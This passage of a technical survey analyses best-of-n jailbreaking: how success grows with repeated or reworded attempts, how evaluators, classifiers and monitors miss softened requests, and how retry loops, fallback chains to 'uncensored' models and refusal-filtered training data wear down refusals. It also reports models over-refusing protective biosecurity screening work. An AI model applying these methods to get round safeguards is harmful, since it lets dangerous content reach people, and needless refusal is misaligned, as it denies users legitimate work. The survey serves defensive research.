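The last row shows false refusals. Claude blocked none of the 250 normal prompts and Llama blocked one, a question about meeting women. With a sample of this size, the true rate could be as high as 1.5% for Claude and 2.2% for Llama. The normal prompts were not chosen to look dangerous, so they are weak evidence of how the evaluator would treat a biologist or a security researcher. Computation also increases, because every prompt needs 5 or 25 extra calls, although about 12 seem to be enough for Llama.

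Because the attack consists of many attempts, some may get through even at a block rate above 99%. Armstrong and colleagues expect the evaluator to make the attack roughly 500 times harder. On that estimate, 10,000 attempts against the evaluator would be equivalent to about 20 without it. On GPT-4o, 50 undefended attempts broke 42% of requests. The evaluator would probably do better than the estimate suggests, because nearly all of the prompts it missed asked for racist abuse, pornography or one-sided political articles. An attacker who kept trying might repeatedly succeed with those and still get no help with a weapon. However, the researchers tested fixed lists of prompts and did not run the repeated attack against the evaluator and the answering model together.

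It is also unclear how much the evaluator would help against an ordinary retry loop. Llama missed 2 of the 159 plain requests, a higher rate than for any of the augmented sets, and the researchers suggest that scrambled text itself makes a prompt look suspicious. A scaffold that rewords a refused request in fluent English lacks that signal. An early design by Bayoumi and colleagues, which used a classifier to decide which prompts needed protection, did worse. The classifier passed 116 of 300 HarmBench requests as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks.

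Checking answers instead of prompts worked less well in Armstrong and colleagues' first test. A Llama evaluator blocked only 760 of the 1,000 answers to prompts that had worked on Llama. Some of the other 240 may not have been very harmful, since they had been judged with a different prompt. The answer check did catch all three successful prompts that one of the prompt evaluators had missed, so the two checks may be worth combining.

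Bayoumi and colleagues combined safety instructions around every prompt with a check of every answer by the same model. On Qwen 2.5 7B, this reduced the success rate of their ten-attempt attack from 74% to 45%. But false refusals on XSTest's harmless but dangerous-looking prompts rose from 9.6% to 19.6% with Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% with Llama 3.1 8B. This is a different defence, but the increases show why a low false refusal rate on normal prompts should do little to reassure users with unusual but legitimate questions.

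### The attack on later models

Small models released or retested since the original experiments have not proved noticeably harder to jailbreak. Feng and colleagues made 1,000 augmented attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests. GPT-4.1 mini, released by OpenAI in April 2025, complied with 93% or 89% of the requests, depending on which of two automatic judges graded the responses. In the original study, GPT-4o mini had reached 85% after the same number of attempts, with human review. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates under the two judges were 98% and 88%.

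In *Depth, Not Breadth* (July 2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues repeated the attack on three open models, with 100 attempts at each of 100 requests. Without a defence, it succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, 92% to Qwen 2.5 7B and 62% to Gemma 2 9B. With SAGE, a defence that instructs the model to assess each request before answering it, the rates fell to 3%, 0% and 0%, so such an instruction evidently makes random misspelling easy to stop.

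Other attacks did better against SAGE. When the requests were disguised differently, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts on Gemma, while a separate safety classifier stopped only 95.6%. Over 100 attempts per request, however, at least one attempt got past SAGE for 12 of the 100 requests and past the classifier for 10, a difference too small to matter. SAGE's far better rate per attempt gave it no advantage over repeated attempts, so success rates per attempt can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model generating its safety verdict and its answer together, which means that every new attempt also draws a new verdict. They recommend screening in a separate call that always gives the same verdict on the same text.

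A classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same text helps against repeated attempts only while the text stays the same. When Zhang and colleagues put a classifier in front of Llama 3.1 8B and used one disguise without variation, the attack succeeded on 13 of 100 requests. When they also varied the text between attempts, it succeeded on 57. A developer who relies on a classifier to stop repeated attempts should therefore be more wary of a loop that rewords the request than of one that resends it unchanged.

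Training can make a model itself more resistant. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) includes best-of-n attacks on several versions of Llama 3 8B. Its scores average the success rate over stricter and looser grading thresholds, so they are not directly comparable with the rates above. The best-of-n attacks scored 87% against the ordinary model, 60% against the version with circuit breakers, and 15% and 6% against two versions trained on adversarial examples using LAT and MixAT, respectively. The study's own, more sophisticated attack scored 78% and 66% against those last two versions, so resistance to random variation does not extend to every attack.

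Companies have also put stronger classifiers around their models. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers for both requests and answers that reduced the success rate of jailbreaks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to under 5%. The original best-of-n attack had succeeded on 78% of requests to the same model, but the two results measure different things. A 5% success rate could still grow over many attempts if the wording changes each time.

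*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) provides the closest evidence for recent frontier models. Franco sent 7,826 harmful requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, each in six fixed disguises, such as encoded text or role-play. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Of the 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 produced harmful answers from Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 from Fable 5 (0.04%). Even if every success involved a different request, six attempts produced a harmful answer for no more than about 1% of requests on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5.

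These figures suggest that simple disguises now achieve very little, but they cannot show that the original attack no longer works, because six fixed disguises are a much weaker test than hundreds of random variants. Rewording by another language model was more effective, and its most effective form succeeded on 8.5% of requests with Opus 4.8 and 5.0% with Fable 5, usually within the first one or two rounds of revision. Rewording succeeded on 8.8% with the newer Fable 5.1, though Franco used a different attacking model for that test.

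Resistance also varies with the subject of the request. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, reports that breaking one model's safeguards took about five hours for requests about biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The speaker attributes the gap to companies' investment in protecting against a few kinds of misuse. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* measures robustness by what an attacker would have to pay for a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. This price varied more than a hundredfold between models. A retry limit that is safe for one model and subject may therefore be far too high for another model or subject.

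## How success grows with the number of attempts

When harmful requests differ in their chance of success per attempt, the overall success rate grows more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula for a single request would suggest. Suppose that half the requests in a test have a 10% chance of success on each attempt and the other half have a 0.1% chance. After 50 attempts, nearly all of the easy half have produced a harmful answer, but only about 5% of the hard half have. The success rate is then 52%, whereas it would be over 92% if every request had the average chance of about 5%. Any further rise has to come almost entirely from the hard requests, so another 950 attempts bring the rate only to about 82%.

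To predict the result of a long attack from a short test, researchers need to know how many very hard requests there are.

### The power law

Hughes and colleagues found that a simple formula fits the results of their best-of-n attack on most models:

−log(ASR) = *aN*^(−*b*)

ASR is the success rate after *N* attempts, as a fraction, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted separately for each model. When the success rate is high, −log(ASR) is close to the share of requests that have not yet produced a harmful answer. The formula then implies that every tenfold increase in attempts divides this share by about the same number.

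The attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 41% of requests after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000, so −log(ASR) fell from 0.89 to 0.46, or to 52% of its earlier value. A forecast that assumes it falls by the same proportion over the next tenfold increase in attempts gives 0.24, or a success rate of 79%. The measured rate after 10,000 attempts was 78%.

Hughes and colleagues made such forecasts more carefully, by fitting the formula to many points from the first 1,000 attempts. They predicted the success rate at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and speech. The average error was 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models on which the attack eventually worked best.

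Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticise this way of fitting because the points on the curve all come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and some are more precise than others. A power law also usually appears only at large *N*, so a line fitted to a short test may have the wrong slope.

The power law appears only in the average over requests. The probability that all *N* attempts at a single request fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this exponential fall for each request in the best-of-n data.

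They also proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent *b* at large *N* if and only if the density of requests with chance *p* is proportional to *p*^(*b*−1) as *p* approaches zero. When *b* is below 1, this density rises as *p* approaches zero, so the set has a long tail of very hard requests. Each would eventually succeed, but some always need far more attempts than have been made so far.

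Llama 3 8B was an exception, as its success rate rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that every request to it succeeded within the permitted attempts, so there was no tail of very hard requests. Some of those successes were probably judge errors, since Hughes and colleagues reported a 94% success rate for their undefended Llama model after human review.

### The Beta model

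Feng and colleagues turn this explanation into a forecasting method. They assume that each request has its own fixed chance of success, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its average is α / (α + β). Near zero, its density is proportional to *p*^(α−1), which produces a power law with exponent α.

The unbroken share can be worked out one attempt at a time. Each failed attempt removes mostly easy requests, so those that remain are harder on average. After *j* failures, the chances of the remaining requests follow a Beta distribution with parameters α and β + *j*. The next attempt therefore succeeds on a fraction α / (α + β + *j*) of them and fails on the rest. Multiplying the failure fractions gives the unbroken share after *N* attempts:

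1 − ASR@*N* = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + *N* − 1)/(α + β + *N* − 1)

For large *j*, each factor is close to 1 − α/*j*, and a long product of such factors falls in proportion to *N*^(−α). This gives the approximation

1 − ASR@*N* ≈ *C* × *N*^(−α)

where *C* = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β), and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

For an example, take α = 0.4 and β = 4, which Feng and colleagues used in a simulation. The average chance is about 9%, but half the requests have a chance below 4%, and 12% have a chance below 0.1%. The table compares this mixed set with a set in which every request has the same 9% chance:

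| Attempts | Mixed requests | Identical requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 3 | 21% | 25% |
| 20 | 52% | 85% |
| 100 | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89% | over 99.9% |

A hundred attempts break nearly all of the identical requests but fewer than three quarters of the mixed ones. The next attempt succeeds on only 0.4% of the mixed requests that remain. Breaking 95% of the mixed requests would take about 6,600 attempts on each.

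The last column also gives the chance that at least one user gets a harmful answer when many users each send a different request once. A company that serves them all is therefore more likely to give at least one harmful answer to 20 different requests (85%) than to 20 attempts at one randomly chosen request (52%).

### Forecasts from 100 attempts

Feng and colleagues tested the method on all 12 combinations of three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two automatic judges. They ran every request 10,000 times to establish the true success rates, then made forecasts using only 100 of those attempts. Their preferred forecast keeps the success rate measured at 100 attempts and uses the fitted α only to extend the curve.

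The Beta method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's measured success rate into the formula for a single request, had a mean error of 12.04 points because it treats a request as impossible to break if it had no successes in 100 attempts. With random misspelling on GPT-4.1 mini, the simpler method predicted 77%, the Beta method predicted 89%, and the true rate was 93%.

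The 1.66 points cannot be compared directly with the 4.6 points of the original power law, because the models and the numbers of attempts were different. Kazdan and colleagues had used a Beta distribution in this way before Feng and colleagues, fitting it to the counts of successes, and their forecasts matched or beat those of older methods in every setting they tried. They also recommend devoting more of the test to the hardest requests, because requests with a 25% and a 75% chance of success per attempt give nearly the same result in a long attack.

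Forecasts can be good even if the chances don't follow a Beta distribution. Feng and colleagues' statistical tests did not reject the distribution at the usual threshold in 9 of the 12 combinations, but with only 159 requests they could easily have missed a moderate difference. The tests clearly rejected it in two combinations, and the result in the other was marginal. When the forecasts were wrong, they were more often too low than too high.

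### Attacks that overtake each other

An attack that does better on the first attempt may do worse after many. Feng and colleagues compared random misspelling with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write endings that make a harmful request more likely to succeed. On GPT-4.1 mini, ADV-LLM succeeded more often on the first attempt, but misspelling had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, misspelling had succeeded on 93% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75%.

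The fitted values of α account for this. They are 0.37 for misspelling and 0.16 for ADV-LLM, so ten times as many attempts reduce the unbroken share by about 57% in one case and 31% in the other. ADV-LLM works very well on some requests and almost never on others, so repeating it adds less. (Feng and colleagues remark at one point that a small α means fast growth, but their own formula implies the opposite.)

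Nguyen and colleagues found a similar reversal on Vicuna-7B, an older open model. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat one that wraps it in a fictional story by 32 points, but the rewriting attack could draw up to 25 answers per request and the story attack only one. When the researchers limited both to five answers, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. They also cut the number of separate rewriting searches from five to one, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole change. A comparison of two attacks, or of two retry loops, means little without the number of attempts.

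### Does the exponent stay fixed?

Biroli argues that the success rate does not follow a power law. Averaging Biroli's formula over the variants of one request gives a chance of success of exp(−*E*), where *E* combines the request's basic resistance with the extra resistance of its variants. Across requests, *E* roughly follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), so the chances roughly follow a log-normal one. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the fit gives a median chance of about 1.2%, with two-thirds of requests between 0.2% and 7%.

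A log-normal distribution has far fewer requests with chances of success extremely close to zero than a Beta distribution with a small α. Very hard requests therefore become scarcer as the attack continues, and the exponent rises. On Qwen 2.5 7B, Biroli measured an exponent of 0.33 at 30 attempts and 0.89 at 3,000. The main judge often labelled harmless answers as harmful, but the exponent also rose under a stricter judge, from 0.13 to 0.65.

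If Biroli's account is right, forecasts that assume a fixed exponent will underestimate how often long attacks succeed. Hughes and colleagues reported errors mostly in that direction, as did Feng and colleagues. This fits Biroli's account, though other causes are possible.

Biroli also compared the forecasts by using up to 100 variants per request to predict the results with up to 10,000. On two Qwen models, the log-normal forecast of the unbroken share was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2. The Beta forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.6 on one model and 1.9 on the other.

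Biroli's evidence comes from five small open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen 2.5 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B with and without its chat training, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The 10,000-variant runs covered only the two Qwen chat models. On a second set of 200 requests, the Beta and log-normal forecasts were about equally accurate under the stricter labels. The results are a good reason to distrust a fixed exponent in very long extrapolations, but they don't establish which distribution describes frontier models.

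### The exponential crossover

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report a larger departure from the power law. They sampled answers repeatedly from several Llama and OLMo models, with and without an adversarial string added to the prompt. Without the string, the unbroken share followed a power law. With a strong one, it fell faster, in proportion to

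*k*^(−ν) × exp(−μ*k*)

where *k* is the number of samples and ν and μ are constants. The exponential factor eventually dominates. It was clear for Llama 3.2 3B, while a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law even under attack.

Halder and colleagues attribute the exponential factor to a minimum chance of failure on each sample. Without an attack, some requests almost never produce a harmful answer. A strong adversarial string may give even the safest request, say, a 1% chance of producing one per sample. The share of requests that have produced no harmful answer after 1,000 samples would then be at most 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%.

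Biroli's simpler explanation is that any finite test has a hardest request. Once the others are broken, the curve shows only that request, and the chance that a single request remains unbroken always falls exponentially with the number of attempts. To check this, Biroli took random subsets of the 400 test requests and found that the exponential phase began later in larger subsets. A judge that regularly mistakes refusals for harmful answers would also give each request a minimum chance of being counted as broken.

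Both explanations may be correct, because Biroli added random noise while Halder and colleagues used strings designed to break the model. Repeating Halder and colleagues' experiment with many more requests would help distinguish the explanations. If the crossover depends on the size of the test, it should keep moving to larger numbers of samples, whereas a true minimum chance of success would keep it in place.

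### New wordings and resends

The curves so far count attempts without distinguishing a new wording from another try at the same one. Biroli separates the two, with *N* variants of each request and *M* answers to each variant:

ASR@(*N*, *M*) = average over requests of [1 − (average over variants of (1 − *p*)^*M*)^*N*]

Here *p* is the chance that one answer to a given variant is harmful. The inner average is the probability that a random variant fails *M* times in a row, and raising it to the power *N* gives the probability that all *N* variants fail.

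If every variant had the same chance, only the total number of attempts, *N* × *M*, would matter. But variants differ, and a loop that keeps resending a poor one is stuck with it. Biroli's fit for Llama 3.1 8B implies the following chances of success on a typical request at temperature 1:

| Attempts | One random variant, resent | A new variant each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 16% | 21% |
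| 20 | 34% | 80% |
| 100 | 47% | over 99.9% |

The first few resends help because a good variant may have failed by chance. Later ones help much less, since a variant that keeps failing is more likely to be poor. Biroli shows that, for the same total number of attempts, new variants never do worse than resends in this model. New variants can require more computation, though, because the server has to process each new prompt from the beginning but can reuse earlier processing for a resend.

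For Gemma 2 9B, whose variants differ little, resending the same prompt is nearly as useful as trying a new variant until the number of resends approaches about 15. For Llama, that number is below two.

Biroli did not test paraphrases. A paraphrase may change a request's chance of success more than a misspelling does, or it may keep whatever made the model refuse. The table helps explain why rewording a request differs from resending it, but a scaffold that rephrases requests in fluent English would need its own measurements.

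### Loops with 3 to 20 attempts

The dispute over the power law matters little for an ordinary retry loop, because most scaffolds stop long before the competing forecasts diverge. On Qwen 2.5 3B, the Beta and log-normal forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, and on Qwen 2.5 7B they diverged within a few hundred.

Short loops succeed mainly on the easier requests, while the two distributions differ most in how many extremely hard requests they contain. In the example with α = 0.4 and β = 4, 30% of requests have a chance of success below 1% per attempt. After 20 attempts, these requests contribute less than 2 percentage points of the 52% success rate, so even a large error about them would barely change that rate.

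A developer should still avoid the short formula with *N*^(−α) for so few attempts. In the same example, it gives an impossible success rate of −9% after three attempts, whereas the full product gives 21%. Feng and colleagues provide a correction for small *N*.

It is usually simpler to measure the success rate directly. Running 159 requests 20 times each takes 3,180 outputs, and the same outputs also give the rate for any lower limit. If *c* of the *n* outputs for a request are harmful, the chance that a random selection of *N* contains at least one of them is

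1 − C(*n* − *c*, *N*) / C(*n*, *N*)

where C(*n*, *N*) is the number of ways to choose *N* outputs from *n*. One harmful output in 20 gives a 15% chance for a loop limited to three attempts. When even 20 runs are too expensive, the Beta method can help. In one case, Feng and colleagues used 10 attempts per request to predict a rate of 84.3% after 20, and the true rate was 83.7%.

For a short loop, whether it resends or rewords the request may matter far more than the exact shape of the curve. At 20 attempts, the two columns for Llama differ by 46 points. A developer who measures a loop that resends requests and later adds automatic rewording can't rely on the old figure, even if the retry limit stays the same.

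These forecasts, like the formula for a single request, assume independent attempts, so they do not cover self-correction. Kazdan and colleagues also exclude attacks that adapt to the model's replies.

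## When a retry loop selects against refusals

Best-of-n jailbreaking stops at the first harmful answer because its designers built it to do that. An ordinary retry loop stops when an output passes some other test, such as whether a program can parse it or whether a scoring model finds it helpful. Such a loop can still make harmful compliance more common. The argument has four premises:

1. The model sometimes complies with the harmful request.
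2. The retry condition counts a refusal as a failure.
3. The outcome can vary between attempts.
4. Nothing after the loop rejects the harmful answer.

If all four are true, the system complies more often than the model does on a single attempt. A run that begins with an acceptable answer ends there, as it would without the loop, but some runs that begin with a refusal now end in compliance. The resulting rise in the share of compliant outputs, with the model unchanged, is *selection pressure against refusals*, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

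### Objections to the premises

The first premise fails for any request that the model always refuses. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, took 647 harmful requests from three public collections and sampled eight answers to each from Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model. The model complied at least once with 60 of the requests (9.3%). This suggests that a short loop that only resends the request would matter for a minority of harmful requests.

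Many loops don't meet the second premise, because they retry only after technical errors and pass a refusal on to the user. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of security agents, describes two agents designed to abandon a task at the first refusal the software detects. The detector looks for a stock phrase of apology, inability or policy in a turn with no tool call, or for a notice that the provider's content filter was triggered. But a retry condition can count refusals as failures without mentioning them, so a developer can't rule this out by searching the code for the word "refusal".

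A model may also refuse a request on every attempt, as happened with most of the refusals in Jordan's tests. This is a good objection to the third premise for loops that resend the same request, but a weaker one for loops that reword it. Karne prepared three versions of each request with the same intent, ranging from blunt to indirect. Gemma complied at least once with 12 of the 647 blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer version, and for 86% of these requests, two graders both found at least one answer harmful.

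The most practical objection to the fourth premise is that many systems have a separate safety check, but these checks tend to miss the same requests as the model. Karne tested four safety classifiers, or guards, after setting each to flag 1% of harmless prompts. On the indirect versions, the guards' catch rates were 1.1 to 6.4 times as high for requests that Gemma refused as for those it answered. Of the 344 requests that got through with softer wording, the best guard missed 153 and the worst missed 321. Monitors that read Gemma's internal activations did no better than the best guard. Karne attributes this to the model and the monitors both treating blunt wording as a sign of harm. All of these guards and monitors check the request, so a check of the finished answer might do better.

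Even with a good check, a retry loop can multiply the chance that a harmful answer gets through. Suppose the model complies with a harmful request on 2% of attempts, and a check blocks nine in ten harmful answers. A harmful answer then gets through 0.2% of the time with a single attempt, and about 1.8% of the time, or nine times as often, with a loop that retries refusals for up to ten attempts. If the software also retries after a blocked answer, the chance rises to about 2%, because the model has more opportunities to produce a harmful answer that the check misses.

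### How strong the pressure is

The same model has a 2% chance of complying with the request. If a loop resends the request without limit until the model complies, it returns only the compliant answers, in their original relative proportions, and discards the other 98% of the model's output distribution.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far such a loop moves the outputs from the original distribution:

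D = Σ *Q*(*x*) × log(*Q*(*x*) / *P*(*x*))

Here *P*(*x*) is the probability that a single attempt produces output *x*, and *Q*(*x*) is the probability that the loop ends with *x*. The logarithm is natural, so the divergence is in nats. In the unlimited loop, every compliant answer becomes 1/*p* times as likely as in a single attempt, so the divergence is log(1/*p*). At *p* = 2% this is log 50, or about 3.9 nats.

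A limit of *n* attempts gives a smaller figure. The loop ends in compliance with probability *q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. It doesn't change the proportions among the compliant answers or among the refusals, so only the two totals matter:

D = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

With ten attempts, *q* is about 18.3%. The first term is 0.40 and the second is −0.15, which gives a divergence of about 0.26 nats.

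These figures describe how easily an observer could detect the loop from its outputs. One output from the unlimited loop is 50 times as likely to have come from the loop as from a single attempt. At 0.26 nats per output, the observer would need about 12 outputs on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the loop.

Researchers often use a different formula for best-of-n, log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The derivation assigns each output a percentile *u* by score. The highest of *n* random percentiles has density *nu*^(*n*−1), so an output at percentile *u* becomes *nu*^(*n*−1) times as likely to be the final one. The average of log *u* for the highest of *n* is −1/*n*, so the average logarithm of this factor is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

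Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when the model has a great many possible outputs, each unlikely and each with its own score. A loop that distinguishes only compliance from refusal has just two ranks, and much less to choose between. In their example, the two outcomes are equally likely, and the true divergence never exceeds log 2 while the formula grows without limit. For a compliance rate of *p*, the ceiling is log(1/*p*). The table shows the figures for *p* = 2%:

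| Attempts | Chance of compliance | True divergence (nats) | Best-of-n bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.9% | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 0.26 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 86.7% | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 3.91 | 5.91 |

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to a family of related measures. The most extreme of these implies that best-of-n can make an output at most *n* times as likely, a simpler limit that may be more useful to a developer. Ten attempts can therefore raise a 2% compliance rate to at most 20%, which is close to the actual 18.3%.

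A low divergence does not show that a loop is safe. The ten-attempt loop makes harmful compliance nine times as common with a divergence of only 0.26 nats. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) warn more generally in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that a tiny but well-targeted change can substantially alter a model's behaviour with little divergence.

Their main experiment measured what happens when best-of-n pursues an imperfect score. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement, and smaller models trained on its verdicts chose among the outputs. As *n* increased, the gold score of the chosen outputs first rose and then fell, following

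*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* is the square root of the divergence, and α and β are fitted constants. The score peaks at *d* = α/2β. At twice that *d*, or four times the divergence, selection has lost everything it gained. Gao and colleagues developed the formula on data with up to 1,000 samples and then tested its predictions with up to 60,000.

A loop that rejects refusals can do damage much sooner than this curve suggests. When the request is harmful, the retry condition selects for the worse outcome from the start, so results decline without improving first. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists this immediate decline as one of four possible results of selecting by an imperfect score. Another is steady improvement, which the same loop produces when the model wrongly refuses harmless requests.

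### Five hard cases

A loop selects against refusals if its retry condition accepts answers more often than it accepts refusals. Let *a* be the chance that it accepts a compliant answer and *r* the chance that it accepts a refusal. With no limit on attempts, the odds of compliance in the final output are

*p*/(1 − *p*) × *a*/*r*

If a model complies on 2% of attempts (*p* = 2%), a loop that accepts every answer but retries half of all refusals raises compliance to 3.9%, whether or not the developer intended this.

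Retrying after a network error normally leaves the odds of a refusal unchanged. The connection fails regardless of what the model was going to write, so *a* and *r* are equal. Retrying after a timeout may slightly favour refusals, because a long answer is more likely to exceed the time limit than a short refusal. But if software reports a safety classifier's block as a generic error, a developer who retries all errors will retry refusals without knowing it.

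A form-filling loop is much worse. If a program asks for a list of chemicals and quantities in JSON, a common format for structured data, a refusal written as prose fails to parse, so *r* is zero, and with enough attempts every final output complies. The developer will probably not notice, because the log records the same parsing error for a refusal as for a missing bracket. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a scoring rule of this type, used to collect training data for a family of open models. An output scores 1 if it loads without a validation error and 0 otherwise, apart from a penalty for excessive length. Developers can easily fix the problem by adding a field in which the model can decline and accepting a refusal there as a valid result.

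When best-of-*n* sampling is scored for helpfulness, its effect on refusals depends on how the scorer ranks them. If the scorer always ranks them last, the loop selects against them as strongly as the form-filling loop does. It may also do more harm, because when several outputs comply it picks the most helpful one, which for a harmful request is probably the most dangerous. If the scorer reliably ranks a refusal above a harmful answer, the loop selects for refusals, and the final output complies only when all *n* attempts do. With a model that complies half the time, that would happen in only about 0.1% of ten-sample runs.

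The scorer's training data limit how much selection can improve responses. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the improvement grows roughly with the square root of the divergence, but only until the divergence reaches about the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the scorer. A scorer trained on few comparisons involving dangerous requests is therefore probably unreliable on them, however many samples it ranks. Developers may overlook the problem because users never see the rejected refusals.

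By default, UK AISI's agent sends an automatic "please continue" message whenever the model's turn contains no tool call, asking the model to proceed using its best judgement or submit its answer. The manual attributes such turns to an oversight by the model. But a written refusal usually contains no tool call either, so it gets the same message, as if the work were unfinished. The loop therefore selects against refusals, probably without the developer noticing.

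It is hard to say how strongly a retry loop selects against refusals, because the refusal stays in the conversation and may influence the next attempt. In Jordan's tests, an earlier refusal on an unrelated topic lowered compliance with the next request by 12 to 31 percentage points on five of nine models, but raised it by 11 and 17 points on two others. Checking for refusals can make the reminder safer. The agents in *Beyond Success Rate* do this when the software decides whether to continue, and stop if they find one.

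A fallback chain selects against refusals only if a refusal triggers the switch to another model. The documentation of LiteLLM, a library for calling many companies' models through one interface, includes an example whose purpose would be obvious to any developer who copied it. The sample rule marks a response as failed if it contains a particular refusal phrase, and the request then goes to a second model that the documentation calls "uncensored".

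A chain that switches models only during an outage does not select against refusals, but it can still raise compliance if the backup model refuses less. Suppose the first model complies with 2% of harmful requests and the backup with 30%. If outages send 1% of requests to the backup, overall compliance is 2.3%. If the chain instead sends every refused request to the backup, overall compliance is about 31%. The second figure assumes the two models refuse independently, so the true figure would probably be lower.

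### When overturning refusals is an improvement

Many refusals should be overturned. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports tests in which models were asked to screen 200 stand-in genetic sequences for biosecurity risks, half representing toxins and half harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to examine 94, including 37 harmless ones, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 89, including 18 harmless ones. Screening is protective, so refusing to examine even a toxin stand-in defeated the purpose. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none, so falling back to it would have produced a verdict on every sequence, though perhaps a less accurate one.

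Whether a loop improves a system overall depends on three ratios:

legitimate requests rescued / harmful requests newly answered = (*B*/*H*) × (*f*/*c*) × (*o*/*h*)

*B* and *H* are the numbers of legitimate and harmful requests. The model refuses shares *f* and *c* of these, respectively, on the first attempt, and the loop overturns shares *o* and *h* of those refusals.

A hypothetical service receives 10,000 requests and allows up to three attempts at each. The model complies with each harmful request on 2% of attempts, so two retries overturn about 4% of its initial refusals of harmful requests. The example assumes that the loop overturns 5% of false refusals, which is a fairly generous figure. In Jordan's tests, at most 15% of any model's false refusals were unstable, and a fresh attempt at an unstable prompt succeeded about 23% of the time. At those rates, two retries would overturn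 about 6% of false refusals for the most changeable model and less than 1% for the most stable.

| Harmful share of requests | False refusal rate | Legitimate requests rescued | Harmful requests newly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 25 | 0.4 |
| 1% | 5% | 25 | 4 |
| 1% | 20% | 99 | 4 |
| 10% | 5% | 23 | 39 |
| 50% | 5% | 13 | 194 |

If a harmful answer and a false refusal count equally, the loop does more good than harm in the first three rows. But a harmful answer is usually worse than a false refusal. If it is ten times as bad, the loop still improves the service when 0.1% of requests are harmful. When 1% are harmful, the loop improves the service if the false refusal rate is 20% but makes it worse if the rate is 5%. Retrying is therefore much easier to justify for the biology assistant, which has many false refusals, than for a general chatbot with few.

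Developers rarely know the harmful share, which may rise once attackers discover that the service retries. A safer way to improve the third ratio is to retry only when a separate check finds the request legitimate. In the second row, a check that approved 95% of the legitimate requests and 10% of the harmful ones would leave about 24 rescued requests and 0.4 new harmful answers. Karne's results suggest that 10% is optimistic, because the harmful requests that a guard approves tend to be those the model will answer.

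### When the outputs become training data

A retry loop normally affects only the current request, because it doesn't change the model. The effect can become permanent if the developer saves the accepted outputs and trains a model on them. If the loop rejects refusals, the training data will include examples of compliance with harmful requests but no refusals of them.

Repeated rounds of retrying and training can strengthen the effect. If the model complies with each harmful request on 2% of attempts, ten attempts per request produce a training example for about 18% of those requests. If training on these examples raises the compliance rate to 10%, the next round would produce an example for about 65% of the requests, and the model trained on them would probably refuse even less.

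Training on selected outputs is common. Beirami and colleagues give Llama 2 as an example of a model trained further on the results of best-of-n. For most of the single-question data in Hermes 4, a second model graded each answer, usually on its coherence, relevance, complexity, style and tone. The software revised each failing answer until it passed or reached a limit, and discarded any example that still failed. Teknium and colleagues trained on what remained. A refusal could easily fail a test of relevance, so a pipeline like this might remove refusals even though nobody wrote a rule against them.

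Some developers have deliberately removed refusals from training data. Hartford's reasoning in *uncensored models* is that open models trained on ChatGPT's answers learn from the refusals in that data when to refuse and how to word it. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) compares two versions of Llama 2 7B, one fine-tuned on a general set of instructions and answers and the other on the same set after a keyword filter had removed the refusals. The researchers filtered the data to get rid of confusing examples that began with a refusal and then complied.

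| | Refusals kept | Refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers on HarmBench | 20.8% | 59.1% |
| Toxic answers on ToxiGen | 3.3% | 65.9% |
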